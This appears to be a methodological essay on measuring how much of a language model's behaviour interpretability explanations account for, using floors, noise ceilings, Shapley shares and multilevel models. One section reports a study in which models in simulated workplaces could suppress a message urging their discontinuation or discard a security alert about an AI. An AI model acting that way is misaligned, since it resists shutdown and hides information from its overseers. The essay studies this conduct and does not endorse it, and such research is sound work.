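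Nanda's best example was a copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small. It lowers the probability of repeating a word from earlier in the text when other components are raising that probability. Restricting the head to roughly this behaviour recovered 77% of its effect on the loss. A stricter account, which also specified what information determines where the head attends, recovered only 30–40%. Shlegeris said 30–40% was not a complete explanation, and that the standard might need to be "many nines of reliability".

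The test itself might cause some of the missing performance. Nanda argued that replacing a component puts the rest of the network in an unfamiliar state, for example by changing the scale of the numbers it receives or by removing something that another head normally cancels out. Shlegeris saw no reason to assume that this explains the loss, since the explanation being tested might be wrong in some important way. One remedy, which Greenblatt accepted in principle, is to retrain the rest of the model with the explanation in place. But the retrained network might learn to compensate for a bad explanation, so that result would be hard to interpret too.

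Nanda also asked about scoring explanations by how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 they account for. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the percentage and leaves open how high it must be. He was right about the arithmetic. If GPT-2 gets 90% of the way from word frequencies to GPT-4, a score of 95% measured from word frequencies becomes 50% measured from GPT-2, and 99% becomes 90%. The rescaling is still useful for the criterion, because "more than half" is a demanding requirement when measured from GPT-2 but almost trivial when measured from word frequencies.

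A higher floor is easier to find for narrow tasks, where models often differ by much more than they do in average loss. Shlegeris suggested choosing tasks on which a large model is far better than a small one, and looking for an explanation that gets 80% of the way from the small model's performance to the large one's. Greenblatt doubted that this was feasible with the methods of the time. He gave a similar example, using a set of programming problems on which GPT-4 scored 50% and GPT-3.5 scored 20%. He said that an explanation that reached 40% would be impressive. With GPT-3.5 as the floor, it would have recovered two-thirds of the difference.

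In the comments, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, recommended repeatedly studying whatever remains unexplained until the explanation reaches 99%, which is close to what the criterion requires. Rohin Shah replied that researchers had tried this. With existing methods, an explanation that recovers 99% has to include a large fraction of the model. Shah suspected that the models were messy at that level of detail, while Wentworth blamed primitive methods. If Shah is right, the finest levels in a series will be very long.

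### Converting lost performance into training compute

Greenblatt suggested dropping the floor and instead looking up the loss on a curve of loss against training compute. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did this for an SAE with 16 million features in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They inserted its reconstruction into GPT-4's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, and measured the loss. They then estimated the compute needed to train a language model with the same loss.

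By the usual measure, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The percentage is so high because 0% is defined as the loss when the whole residual stream is set to zero. That wrecks the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction does much better.

The two figures can both be right, as an invented curve shows. Suppose that a model trained with a fraction c of the original compute has a loss of 1.7 + 1.3 × c^(−0.05), so the original model's loss is 3.0. Suppose also that the loss is 11 when the residual stream is zeroed and 7.5 when predictions use only word frequencies.

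| Equivalent compute | Loss | Recovered, residual stream zeroed | Recovered, word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 3.05 | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 3.16 | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| 1% | 3.34 | 95.8% | 92.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.54 | 93.3% | 88.1% |

Each tenfold cut in compute adds only about 0.2 to the loss, so after a thousandfold cut, 93% of the loss still appears to be recovered. This is also why Greenblatt's threshold was so close to 100%.

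Paulo and Belrose made a similar comparison with Pythia 160M, using its training checkpoints. Replacing one layer with the transcoder, before using any natural-language explanations, raised the model's loss to that of a checkpoint that had seen 25% of the data. Inserting a single SAE into the residual stream raised it to that of a checkpoint that had seen about 10%. They couldn't be more precise because the checkpoints' loss on their sample of text did not fall steadily during training. Checkpoints are also an imperfect proxy for compute, since someone with a tenth of the compute would probably train a smaller model rather than stop training the same one early.

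Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) may have the best result so far, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, though their model was small, with 67 million parameters. They rewrote its weights, rather than its activations, as a sum of many simple subcomponents, plus a correction for whatever the sum misses. With every subcomponent switched on and the correction left out, the rewritten model recovered about 82% of the original's pretraining compute. The shortfall comes from the rewriting alone, whereas an explanation of a particular prediction would use only a small fraction of the subcomponents. Across the different ways of running the rewritten model, the loss ranged from 2.72 to 3.02, against 2.71 for the original. Bushnaq and colleagues remark that papers rarely report recovered compute.

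One reason is that researchers need a series of comparable models or checkpoints, which many developers don't release. The measure also has limits as a replacement for explained share. Two models with the same loss can have different abilities, so "10% of the compute" doesn't show which abilities have been lost. Percentages of compute also don't divide among levels as variance does. And there is no reason to expect a behaviour like refusal to improve steadily with compute, so a curve would not help there. A researcher studying refusals could instead use an older model's log-odds as the floor, so that an explanation gets credit only for explaining how the new model differs.

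### Ceilings and measurement noise

The ceiling should be below 100% when the measurements contain randomness that no explanation could predict. Suppose a researcher estimates the log-odds of refusal from a limited number of answers to each prompt, and the random errors in these estimates have a variance of 2. The variance of the measurements is then 10.25 + 2 = 12.25. Someone who knew the true log-odds of every prompt would still have an average squared error of 2, so the ceiling is 10.25 / 12.25, or 83.7%.

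| Source | Share of measured variance | Share of explainable variance |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 73.5% | 87.8% |
| Wording | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| Details | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Measurement noise | 16.3% | none |

Topic's raw share is 73.5%. Dividing by the ceiling gives 87.8%, the same as without noise.

Neuroscientists have long had this problem, because a neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture. They show each picture several times, estimate the noise from the differences between repeats, and compare their models with the resulting "noise ceiling". Likewise, if a researcher measures every prompt twice, with independent errors, the correlation between the two sets of measurements estimates the ceiling on R² (83.7% here). For studies that report the correlation between prediction and measurement, the ceiling is the square root of this, 0.915.

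Repeats also raise the ceiling. Averaging ten measurements of each prompt cuts the noise variance to 0.2, which raises the ceiling to 98.1% and topic's raw share to 86.1%. If the researcher can read the probability of refusal directly from the model's output, the noise disappears and the ceiling is 100%. Where this is possible, it is better than correcting for noise afterwards, because an error in the ceiling causes an error in the score. If the researcher overestimated the noise variance as 3, the ceiling would appear to be 75.5%, and topic would appear to explain 97.3% of the explainable variance.

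Evaluators also have to choose which randomness to exclude. In the smaller LLaMA models that Kunievsky and Evans tested, randomness between repeated answers limited any explanation based on the prompt to less than 50% of the variance. It seems fairer to require a coarse level to explain most of the explainable variance, but that limit should then be reported next to the score, because an explanation can reach 100% of a low limit and still be a poor guide to what the model will do next.

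An explanation of a language model should reproduce the model's predictions, including the bad ones. Its target is therefore different from the lowest achievable loss on text, which is the limit for a model of text and, as Vaintrob notes, is related to the entropy of text. If replacing a layer with its explanation reduced the loss, the explanation would have recovered more than 100% but would still be wrong about the layer. KL divergence from the original model's predictions avoids this problem because it is zero only when the two sets of predictions match.

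Some limits come from the method, not the measurements. Gao and colleagues found that a curve fitted their SAEs' error much better if it included a term that remains however many features the SAE has. By their formula for GPT-4, an SAE that uses 32 features at a time would leave about 20% of the variance in the activations unexplained even with an unlimited dictionary, and one that uses 128 would leave about 18%. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise. Another type of explanation might account for some of the missing 20%, so it would be a mistake to divide an SAE's score by 80%.

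### Completeness

The economist Drew Fudenberg and colleagues define the completeness of a theory as its improvement on a naive prediction (the floor), divided by the improvement that the best possible prediction (the ceiling) would make. In the noisy refusal example, the naive prediction has an error of 12.25, the topic rule 3.25 and the best possible prediction 2, so the completeness of the topic rule is (12.25 − 3.25) / (12.25 − 2), which is again 87.8%.

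"Best possible" means the best prediction from the recorded variables. If the researcher recorded only topic and wording, the small details would count as unpredictable along with the noise. The lowest achievable error would rise to 2.25, and the topic rule would be 90% complete. With enough data, a researcher can estimate this minimum by grouping the prompts that match on every recorded variable and predicting the average for each group. When there are too many combinations, a flexible machine-learning model can give an estimate, but its error may be higher than the true minimum, which would make the theory look more complete than it is.

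Completeness and the noise ceiling together help show whether an explanation needs new variables or better use of the ones it has. Suppose an explanation based on topic and wording accounts for 40% of the measured variance, and repeated measurements put the noise ceiling at 84%. If the best prediction from topic and wording accounts for 42%, the explanation is 95% complete, and improving it further would gain very little, so the researcher needs to record something new about the prompts. If the best prediction accounts for 80%, the researcher has already recorded the right variables and needs a better explanation based on them.

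## Crediting each level with what it adds

After settling the behaviour, the floor and the ceiling, a researcher can score the levels one at a time:

1. Put the levels in order from coarse to fine, and divide the prompts at random into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Fit the coarsest level to the training set, then calculate its explained share on the held-out set.
3. Add the next level, fit again, and calculate the explained share on the same held-out prompts.
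4. Record the new level's increment, and test whether it could be due to chance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each finer level.

The held-out set is necessary because extra coefficients improve the fit to the training data even when they are useless. Suppose someone adds 40 coefficients to the topic rule for prompt properties that have no effect on refusals, and fits them to 200 prompts. They would appear to explain about 2.4% of the variance, as much as the small details really do. On new prompts, they would increase the prediction error by about 3% of the variance.

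A single split leaves fewer prompts for fitting and for scoring. Cross-fitting avoids this by dividing the prompts into, say, five parts and predicting each part with a fit to the other four, so every prompt contributes to the score. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, use cross-fitting to estimate how much the best possible prediction loses, in R² or deviance, when it can no longer use a group of variables. Testing whether the loss is exactly zero is harder. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) describes one solution, which is to split the data into independent halves and estimate the score with the group on one half and without it on the other.

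If the coarser explanation is already complete, we should expect the finer one to do worse on held-out data, because it has to estimate coefficients whose true values are zero. The economists Clark and West pointed this out in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* and proposed subtracting the average squared difference between the two models' predictions from the larger model's squared error. According to *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments*, this correction is now the norm in economic forecasting, although the theory does not strictly guarantee the normal distribution that the test relies on. The corrected figure helps show whether a variable matters at all, but researchers applying the criterion should still report the uncorrected increment, because the criterion scores explanations as stated, including any badly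 estimated coefficients.

### Testing an increment

The F test compares two nested linear models using their fit to the training data, with a correction for the extra coefficients:

F = [(RSS of coarse − RSS of fine) / q] / [RSS of fine / (n − p)].

RSS is the sum of squared errors, n is the number of prompts, p is the number of coefficients in the finer model, and q is how many of those the coarser model lacks. If the extra coefficients are useless, F should be around 1. *Conducting Inference*, a chapter of regression lecture notes, works through a simulated example with ducks and geese. Giving each kind of bird its own curve, instead of one shared shape, takes three more coefficients and cuts the RSS from 2,436 to 851. F is 57, a value that would almost never occur by chance.

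The likelihood-ratio test is the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes such as single refusals. Its statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the finer and the coarser model. If the extra coefficients are useless and the sample is large, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom, one for each extra coefficient. Only 5% of its values then exceed 3.8 when there is one extra coefficient, or 12.6 when there are six.

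In *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions*, a 2015 lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, Shalizi explains that the F test is a special case of the likelihood-ratio test and sets out what each assumes. The F test needs a linear relationship and independent, normally distributed errors with constant variance, though *Conducting Inference* adds that it often tolerates non-normal errors. The likelihood-ratio test applies much more widely, but the coarser model must not fix a parameter at the edge of its possible range. Setting a variance to zero does this, which matters for multilevel estimation. Of these assumptions, prompt sets probably violate independence most often, since ten paraphrases of one request are not ten independent observations.

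A significant increment can still be negligible. Suppose that one of the small details in the refusal example is whether the request ends with a full stop, and that this shifts the log-odds by 0.05 either way. That moves an even chance of refusal by about one percentage point and accounts for 0.02% of the variance. Adding it to topic and wording gives the following results, ignoring sampling error:

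| Prompts | Increment | F | Probability of so large an F by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02% | 0.97 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 10.1 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 101 | about 10⁻²³ |

The increment is the same in every row, but the evidence that it isn't zero becomes overwhelming as the sample grows. Researchers can easily run thousands of prompts through an AI model, so their samples will often be as large as the one in the bottom row. They should therefore report the size of each increment with a confidence interval, and treat the test as a minimum requirement. The interval also helps with small samples, where a test can miss a large effect.

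A significant result also doesn't mean that the finer explanation is right. Shalizi simulated 200 points from a curve that falls and then rises, and fitted a straight line to them. The line was badly wrong, but it fit so much better than a flat line that even the largest p-value in his repeated simulations was around 10⁻³⁵. An explanation of refusals could likewise fit much better than the level before it and still get the form of the relationship wrong.

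A researcher who tries dozens of candidate levels and keeps the significant ones will overstate their increments. The same bias appeared in a simulation in *Conducting Inference*, where a real effect of 0.5 reached significance in only about 34% of samples and the significant estimates were too large on average. The remedy is to choose the levels using one part of the data and calculate the published increments using a separate part.

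### When levels overlap

If two levels carry some of the same information, their credit depends on which one is added first. Suppose two groups of factors, A and B, help predict refusals. Compared with a constant guess, A alone raises the log-likelihood by 60, B alone by 50, and both together by 90.

| | Entered first | Entered last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 (67%) | 40 (44%) | 50 (56%) |
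| Group B | 50 (56%) | 30 (33%) | 40 (44%) |

The separate gains add up to 110, which is 20 more than the joint gain. Either group can supply those 20 units, and whichever enters first is credited with all of them. The likelihood-ratio test can't show which group should get the credit, because both groups pass it easily even when they enter last. With six coefficients each, their statistics would be 80 and 60, against a threshold of 12.6.

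For linear models, the statistician Ulrike Grömping shows where the shared credit comes from in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007). Take two variables with a variance of 1, effects b₁ and b₂, and a correlation of r. The variance credited to the first variable is

- b₁² + 2b₁b₂r + b₂²r² if it enters first,
- b₁²(1 − r²) if it enters last.

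The variable that enters first is credited with all of the shared term, 2b₁b₂r, and part of the other variable's own contribution. In the refusal example, b is 3 for topic and 1 for wording. If three-quarters of the prompts on sensitive topics use the wording that raises refusals, and three-quarters of the prompts on harmless topics use the opposite wording, then r is 0.5 and the total variance is 13.25. Topic explains 92.5% of that variance if it enters first, but only 50.9% if it enters after wording.

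The best remedy is to write prompts in which the factors vary independently. Then r is zero, and the order in which factors enter a linear model no longer affects their shares of variance. Order can still affect the shares when they are measured by log-likelihood. In the original refusal example, where topic and wording are independent, wording removes 0.024 of the entropy if it enters after topic but only 0.006 if it enters first, because wording predicts refusal poorly when we don't know the topic.

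### A fixed order or an average over orders

The last column of the table for groups A and B gives each group's Shapley value, which is used in cooperative game theory to divide a joint payoff among players. A player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds on joining, averaged over every possible order of joining. For explanations, the payoff is the explained share or the gain in log-likelihood, and the values always sum to the full model's total.

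Ten factors have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, each of which needs its own fit. When that is too many, researchers can average over a random sample of orders, as *Explaining heatwaves with machine learning* (2023) recommends. The same paper cites a proof by Young (1985) that no rule other than averaging over all orders is both symmetric and monotonic. Roughly, symmetric means that the names of the factors make no difference, and monotonic means that a factor never loses credit when its contributions go up.

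Averaging is attractive when the factors have no natural order, because a researcher free to choose the order could credit group A with 67% or 44%, whichever was more convenient. Grömping also gives a causal argument for averaging. If a variable affects the outcome only through two others, its coefficient is zero once those two are in the model, but calling the variable irrelevant would be odd. Averaging gives it some credit. An early component of a neural network that acts only through later ones would be in the same position.

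For nested levels, though, averaging over orders gives the coarse level too little credit. The explanation by topic and wording already contains the explanation by topic, so topic adds nothing if it enters second. Its average would be (87.8% + 0%) / 2 = 43.9%, and a coarse level that explains most of the variance would appear to fail the criterion. The coarse level goes first because it is simpler, which averaging doesn't take into account. With a fixed order, each increment measures how much the predictions improve when we accept the next level of detail.

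*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) raises two objections to Shapley values in regression. Shapley values depend on every possible submodel, including ones of no interest. They also shrink when variables duplicate each other, because d identical copies each get 1/d of the credit. If an interpretability researcher described topic with ten equivalent features, each would get 8.8% of the variance instead of 87.8%, and a reader might conclude that no single feature mattered much.

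The average isn't unique either, since someone has to choose the weights. Grömping compares the plain average with a weighted one by Barry Feldman, which favours orders in which the strongest variables come first and gives no credit to a variable whose coefficient is zero. For the correlated refusal prompts, the choice makes a large difference:

| Rule | Topic | Wording | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
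| Topic first | 92.5% | 5.7% | 1.9% |
| Wording first | 50.9% | 47.2% | 1.9% |
| Plain average (Shapley) | 71.7% | 26.4% | 1.9% |
| Feldman's weighted average | 88.3% | 9.8% | 1.9% |

The levels need a fixed order because the criterion defines them as running from coarse to fine. Factors within a level often have no order, and averaging over the possible orders is then fairer. In either case, researchers should publish each factor's credit when it enters first and when it enters last, since a wide gap means that the credit depends heavily on the rule used to assign it.

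### The UK study of unsanctioned behaviour

The UK AI Security Institute's April 2026 study of unsanctioned behaviour applies a Shapley share to two groups of factors. Järviniemi and colleagues tested 23 language models in 11 environments, most of them simulated workplaces, where a model could act against people's intentions. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the AI. In another, a spam filter could discard a security alert about an AI.

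The team varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent that pursues goals and weighs consequences, and six were not.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the AI has a stated goal | Instructions about avoiding misaligned behaviour |
| Whether its goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
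| Whether it faces replacement or another threat | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant content |
| Whether the unsanctioned act would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether its reasoning is private | Name of the tag that marks its reasoning |

They set the factors at random, independently of each other, and collected 628,653 samples. About 21% showed unsanctioned behaviour, but only after the team had reworked the environments to elicit it, because the first versions typically produced none. They then fitted logistic regressions of the form

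log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where each c gives the effect of one factor's values and b is a separate constant for each environment.

For each model they compared four regressions, with log-likelihoods A (strategic factors only), B (non-strategic factors only), C (all 12) and D (none, only the constants). Writing A′ = A − D, B′ = B − D and C′ = C − D for the gains, they defined

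strategic share = (A′ − B′ + C′) / 2C′.

This is the two-group Shapley share. The strategic factors add A′ if they enter first and C′ − B′ if they enter last. Their average is (A′ + C′ − B′) / 2, and dividing it by the total gain C′ gives the formula. With gains of 60, 50 and 90, the share is 100 / 180, or 56%, as in the earlier table. Because the factors varied independently, the two groups' gains probably overlapped little, so a fixed order might have given similar results.

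Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the explained part, and for most models the share was between 30% and 70%. These figures cover 17 of the 23 models. The team left out the other six because their data were inconclusive, with more than a 5% probability that at least one of the regressions with factors fitted worse than the one without. For those models, the estimates would have largely reflected the team's starting assumptions.

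Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that strategic factors are a significant influence on unsanctioned behaviour, but they find it "somewhat unclear how to interpret these numbers" and can't tell whether a share of one half is high or low. Their caution seems right, partly because the share depends heavily on which environments are included. When they excluded four environments in which the unsanctioned act might be well-intentioned or a mistake, the strategic share fell substantially for the more capable models. Much of the effect of goal conflict came from one of the four, where a user asks the AI to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which counted as unsanctioned.

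The shares also depend on the mix of factor values, just as they depended on the mix of topics for refusals. The AI had a stated goal in 89% of the samples, while each of the three instructions to avoid unwanted or misaligned actions appeared in only 5%. A different mix could have moved the shares in either direction, and the team acknowledges that there is no canonical choice. The non-strategic factors also had more possible values than the strategic ones (34 against 19), which gave them more coefficients that could fit noise. The team did not penalise complexity but estimates that doing so would have raised the strategic share slightly.

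The biggest risk of misreading is mistaking a share of what the factors explained for a share of the total. In a health economics example from *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, the number of days of reduced activity accounts for 56.5% of what a regression explains about visits to the doctor. The regression explains only 22.1% of the total, so the variable's share of the total is 12.5%. In the paper's second example, on car insurance claims, the type of car accounts for about 30% of the explained part and 1% of the total.

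Järviniemi and colleagues estimated how much their regressions explained for a few combinations of model and environment. They ran the same configurations 30 times each to measure the randomness that no prediction could remove. On average, a regression on the 12 factors plus factors specific to each environment explained roughly half of the remaining entropy. In many cases, the 12 factors alone explained much less. The estimates are rough, and one exceeded 100%. But if a regression explained half of the remaining entropy, and strategic factors accounted for half of that, they would explain only a quarter of the remaining entropy. "Unsanctioned behaviour depends on strategic considerations" would then fail as a coarse level, even though the reported share for strategic factors was slightly over half.

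The floor in this study is also higher than a constant guess, because every regression, including the one with no factors, has a separate constant for each environment. Differences between environments therefore count as neither explained nor unexplained. Those differences were large, with the rate of unsanctioned behaviour across all models ranging from about 5% in the environments where the AI prioritises messages to 51% in the one where it reviews transcripts from copies of itself. The formula gives no credit for knowing the environment, which might well be the best coarse explanation in the data.

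## Estimating the shares from data

In the refusal example, the researcher knows the log-odds for every kind of prompt. In practice, researchers must estimate the shares from a limited sample of prompts. Two designs cover most cases.

A multilevel model suits prompts that come in groups, such as the questions in a benchmark or the languages of a translated test. It is most useful when the groups differ in size, or when the conclusions should extend to untested groups. A full factorial design suits prompts built from a few interchangeable parts. The researcher runs every combination, and the variance splits exactly into the effects of single parts, pairs of parts and so on.

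### Prompts that come in groups

Suppose a researcher measures the log-odds of refusal for two prompts on each of four topics:

| Topic | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Medicines | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Tax | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Gardening | −1 | −5 | −3 |

Predicting each prompt's log-odds from its topic's average explains 55.6% of the variance, but this doesn't by itself show that topic is enough for a coarse level. Prompts on the same topic differ a lot, and each average is based on only two of them, so the averages would differ by chance even if topic had no effect.

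A multilevel model separates the two kinds of difference:

log-odds = overall mean + topic effect + prompt effect.

In the statistical model, topic effects are draws from a distribution with variance τ², and prompt effects are draws from another with variance σ². Statisticians call these random effects, and call τ² and σ² variance components. "Random" means only that the topics count as a sample from a larger population of topics.

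In the table, the sample variance within each topic is 8, and the variance of the four averages is 6.67. An average of two prompts retains half of the within-topic variance, which is 4, so the estimate of τ² is 6.67 − 4 = 2.67. The share of variance that lies between groups is the intraclass correlation:

τ² / (τ² + σ²) = 2.67 / (2.67 + 8) = 25%.

This is also the correlation we should expect between two prompts on the same topic. In the original refusal example it was 87.8%. Here topic falls from 55.6% to 25%, and no longer qualifies as a coarse level. (Four topics are far too few for a reliable estimate, and a real study would need dozens.)

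The model also revises its estimate for each topic. It moves the topic's average towards the overall mean, keeping only a fraction of the difference:

nτ² / (nτ² + σ²),

where n is the number of prompts on the topic. With two prompts the fraction is 0.4, so the estimate for explosives drops from 3 to 1.2. With 20 prompts it would be 0.87, and the estimate would be 2.6. This is partial pooling, a compromise between ignoring the topics and estimating each one separately.

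*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends the same approach for benchmark scores, because accuracy on a task with few questions is a noisy estimate. In one of its examples, two models really differ in accuracy across three tasks. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the questions, gave an interval of −0.059 to 0.0097 for the difference. The interval includes zero, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the models were equally good. A hierarchical (or multilevel) model reduces the influence of chance variation in the smallest task.

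Pooling makes sense only for groups or prompts of the same kind. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* requires different wordings of a prompt to share the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. If one wording also added an instruction to reason step by step, the wording component would include the effect of reasoning.

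### Nested and crossed groupings

Groupings are nested when each smaller unit belongs to only one larger unit, as a paraphrase belongs to one question. They are crossed when units of two kinds occur in every combination, as when every model answers every question. A crossed design has an extra variance component, the interaction. For example, if one model is unusually good at geography questions, neither its overall ability nor the difficulty of the questions explains that advantage.

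Romanou and colleagues used the nested formula to separate variance between questions from variance within them. But they applied the same kinds of change to every question, so their design was crossed. A crossed analysis could have separated the average harm that typos do from the extra harm they do to particular questions, both of which Romanou and colleagues count as variance within a question. Their analysis is enough to measure how brittle a model is, but explaining the brittleness would require knowing which of the two is larger.

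*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* reports a fully crossed design in which twelve models each received ten versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle, 100 times per version. The repeats make it possible to separate the interaction between model and prompt version from chance variation between answers.

| Source | Originality | Fluency |
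|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated answers to the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

With only one answer per combination, the last two rows would have merged into a single figure, 22.6% for originality and 44.5% for fluency. According to the paper, whenever an analysis ignores a source of variance, other components absorb it.

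The criterion concerns the behaviour of one model, so these shares also need converting before anyone applies it. *Hidden Measurement Error* points out that when we fix the model, its average effect becomes a constant and adds no variance, but its interaction with the prompts remains. For a typical model in this study, the prompt therefore accounts for (36.4 + 12.1) / (36.4 + 12.1 + 10.6), or 82%, of the variance in originality. For fluency it accounts for 31%, which is still too little for a coarse level but far more than the 4.2% that prompts explain when the variance includes differences between models.

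### Which R² answers which question

A multilevel model has several defensible R²s because it isn't obvious whether differences between groups count as explained variance. *Quantifying Explained Variance in Multilevel Models* (Rights and Sterba, 2019) divides the total variance into five sources and derives 12 measures from them. Ten measures that other statisticians had already proposed estimate only five distinct quantities.

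Suppose a researcher has prompts on many topics and knows two things: how each prompt is worded, and whether its topic is on a list of sensitive subjects. With invented shares, the five sources are:

| Source | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Average effect of wording | 10% |
| Whether the topic is on the list | 40% |
| Differences between topics in the effect of wording | 5% |
| Other differences between topics | 25% |
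| Remaining differences between prompts | 20% |

The third source is slope variation, since a regression represents the effect of wording as a slope. The fourth is intercept variation, meaning that some topics have more refusals than others for reasons that the list doesn't capture. Different questions call for different combinations:

| Question | Calculation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| How much do the two stated rules explain? | (10 + 40) / 100 | 50% |
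| How much is explained if each topic also has its own average and its own effect of wording? | (10 + 40 + 5 + 25) / 100 | 80% |
| Within topics, how much does the average effect of wording explain? | 10 / (10 + 5 + 20) | 28.6% |
| Between topics, how much does the list explain? | 40 / (40 + 25) | 61.5% |

The 50% is a marginal R², and the 80% is a conditional R². The marginal R² is usually the right one for the criterion. The extra 30 percentage points come from fitting separate numbers to each topic, and those numbers don't help with unmeasured topics or explain why one topic leads to more refusals than another. The conditional R² suits someone who only wants to predict responses to new prompts on topics already measured.

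Rights and Sterba show that the conditional version can be very misleading when reported alone. They simulate data in which it is always 0.80. In one case, a variable has the same effect in every group. In another, its average effect is zero, but it raises the outcome in some groups and lowers it in others. In a third, the variable has no effect, and the groups have different averages. They recommend reporting each source of variance separately, as in the first table above.

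Researchers should measure variables that differ within a group, such as wording within a topic, relative to the group's average. Otherwise, the effect of wording could mix with differences between topics that happen to attract different wording. Rights and Sterba take the variances from one fitted model, which guarantees that no R² is negative. An older method compares two fitted models and can produce negative values by chance. Because Rights and Sterba's measures can't be negative, they can't show when an explanation predicts worse than the mean, so researchers still need to score it on held-out prompts.

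A variance component shows where variation occurs but not what causes it. For example, Romanou and colleagues found that changes of wording accounted for more than half the variance on two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, while differences between questions dominated on four others. They suggest that many models have become similarly competent on MMLU and GPQA, so robustness to wording now distinguishes them. But a model that was guessing would also change its answers when the wording changed, and GPQA's science questions are hard enough that the smaller models could plausibly be guessing. A large wording component could therefore reflect either competence or guessing. Rights and Sterba similarly warn that a high R² doesn't show that a statistical model matches the process that generated the data.

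### The unexplained quarter in ReasonBENCH

*ReasonBENCH* compares ten reasoning strategies on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and separately compares 12 models using direct prompts. The tasks include arithmetic puzzles, programming and sonnets, and the team ran each configuration 30 times. The fixed-order analysis of the scores, in which a "system" is either a strategy or a model, gave these shares:

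| | Comparing strategies | Comparing models |
|---|---|---|
| All factors together | 75.2% | 73.3% |
| of which repeat effects | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| of which token use | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Left over | 24.8% | 26.7% |

Repeat effects seem to capture only shifts that a whole run shares, so the leftover quarter of the variance could still be mostly chance on single questions. If a system answered 100 questions by tossing a coin, all the variance in its answers would be chance. Each answer would have a variance of 0.25, but the average score of a run would have a variance of only 0.0025. The repeat effect would therefore be about 1% of the variance, and nearly all the chance variation would be left over.

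The tasks in ReasonBENCH have between 50 and 109 items. If the remaining quarter of the variance were independent luck on each item, it would produce repeat effects of roughly 0.3%. The reported figures are somewhat higher, which suggests that whole runs shift a little, but they are not evidence against a lot of luck on single items.

The order in which effects enter the analysis supports the same conclusion. The analysis accounts for each item's difficulty and each system's particular strengths on each item before it reaches repeat effects. After that, two observations of the same system on the same item can differ only because they come from different runs. If the analysis fits a separate effect for every pair of system and item, the leftover quarter must be almost entirely variation between repeated attempts. Token use would then belong with it, because it enters after those effects and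 can only explain differences between attempts. Adding repeat effects, token use and the leftover quarter together puts variation between attempts at about 32% of the total for strategies and 28% for models.

No explanation based on the prompt alone could account for this variation, so it lowers the maximum share of the variance that such an explanation could cover. The scores varied as much at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose its most probable token, so random token choice can't be the only cause. The paper suggests other causes, including the way providers process requests in batches, and leaves the variance within single problems to future work. The 30 attempts at each problem should already provide the data to measure that variance.

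The three-quarters of the variance assigned to factors also explains less than it seems to, because much of it comes from item difficulty and from interactions involving the system. Estimating a separate effect for every item shows which items are hard, but it doesn't explain why or predict how hard a new item will be. To turn these effects into a level of the hierarchy, a researcher would have to replace the item labels with properties of the items.

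### From language labels to language features

In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) take this step for differences between languages. They tested seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages, and analysed tests of understanding separately from tests of reasoning. The design is crossed because the same models and languages recur across benchmarks, though most benchmarks cover only some of the languages.

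They began with a model that gives each language its own random effect. On the understanding benchmarks, a typical language differed from the average by 7.8 percentage points of accuracy. They then added properties that a researcher can look up without testing the model, such as the language's script, its family, how much text exists in it and how far its grammar is from English. The typical unexplained difference fell to 3.5 points. Their measure of success is

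1 − (variance between languages after adding the properties) / (variance between languages before).

The between-group R² was 79% for understanding and 92% for reasoning, with 90% intervals of 57–93% and 73–99%. These percentages are not shares of all the variance in accuracy. On the understanding benchmarks, the original variance between languages was only about a quarter of the variance between models (0.078² against 0.149²).

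A fuller model then added the interactions and two properties that depend on the AI model as well as the language. One is tokenizer fertility, the number of tokens into which the model splits an average word. The other is how closely the model's internal representation of a language resembles its representation of English. The remaining variance was distributed as follows:

| Component | Understanding | Reasoning |
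|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| Interaction of benchmark and model | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Differences between models in the effect of fertility | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Interaction of model and language | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| Interaction of benchmark and language | 3.6% | 4.3% |
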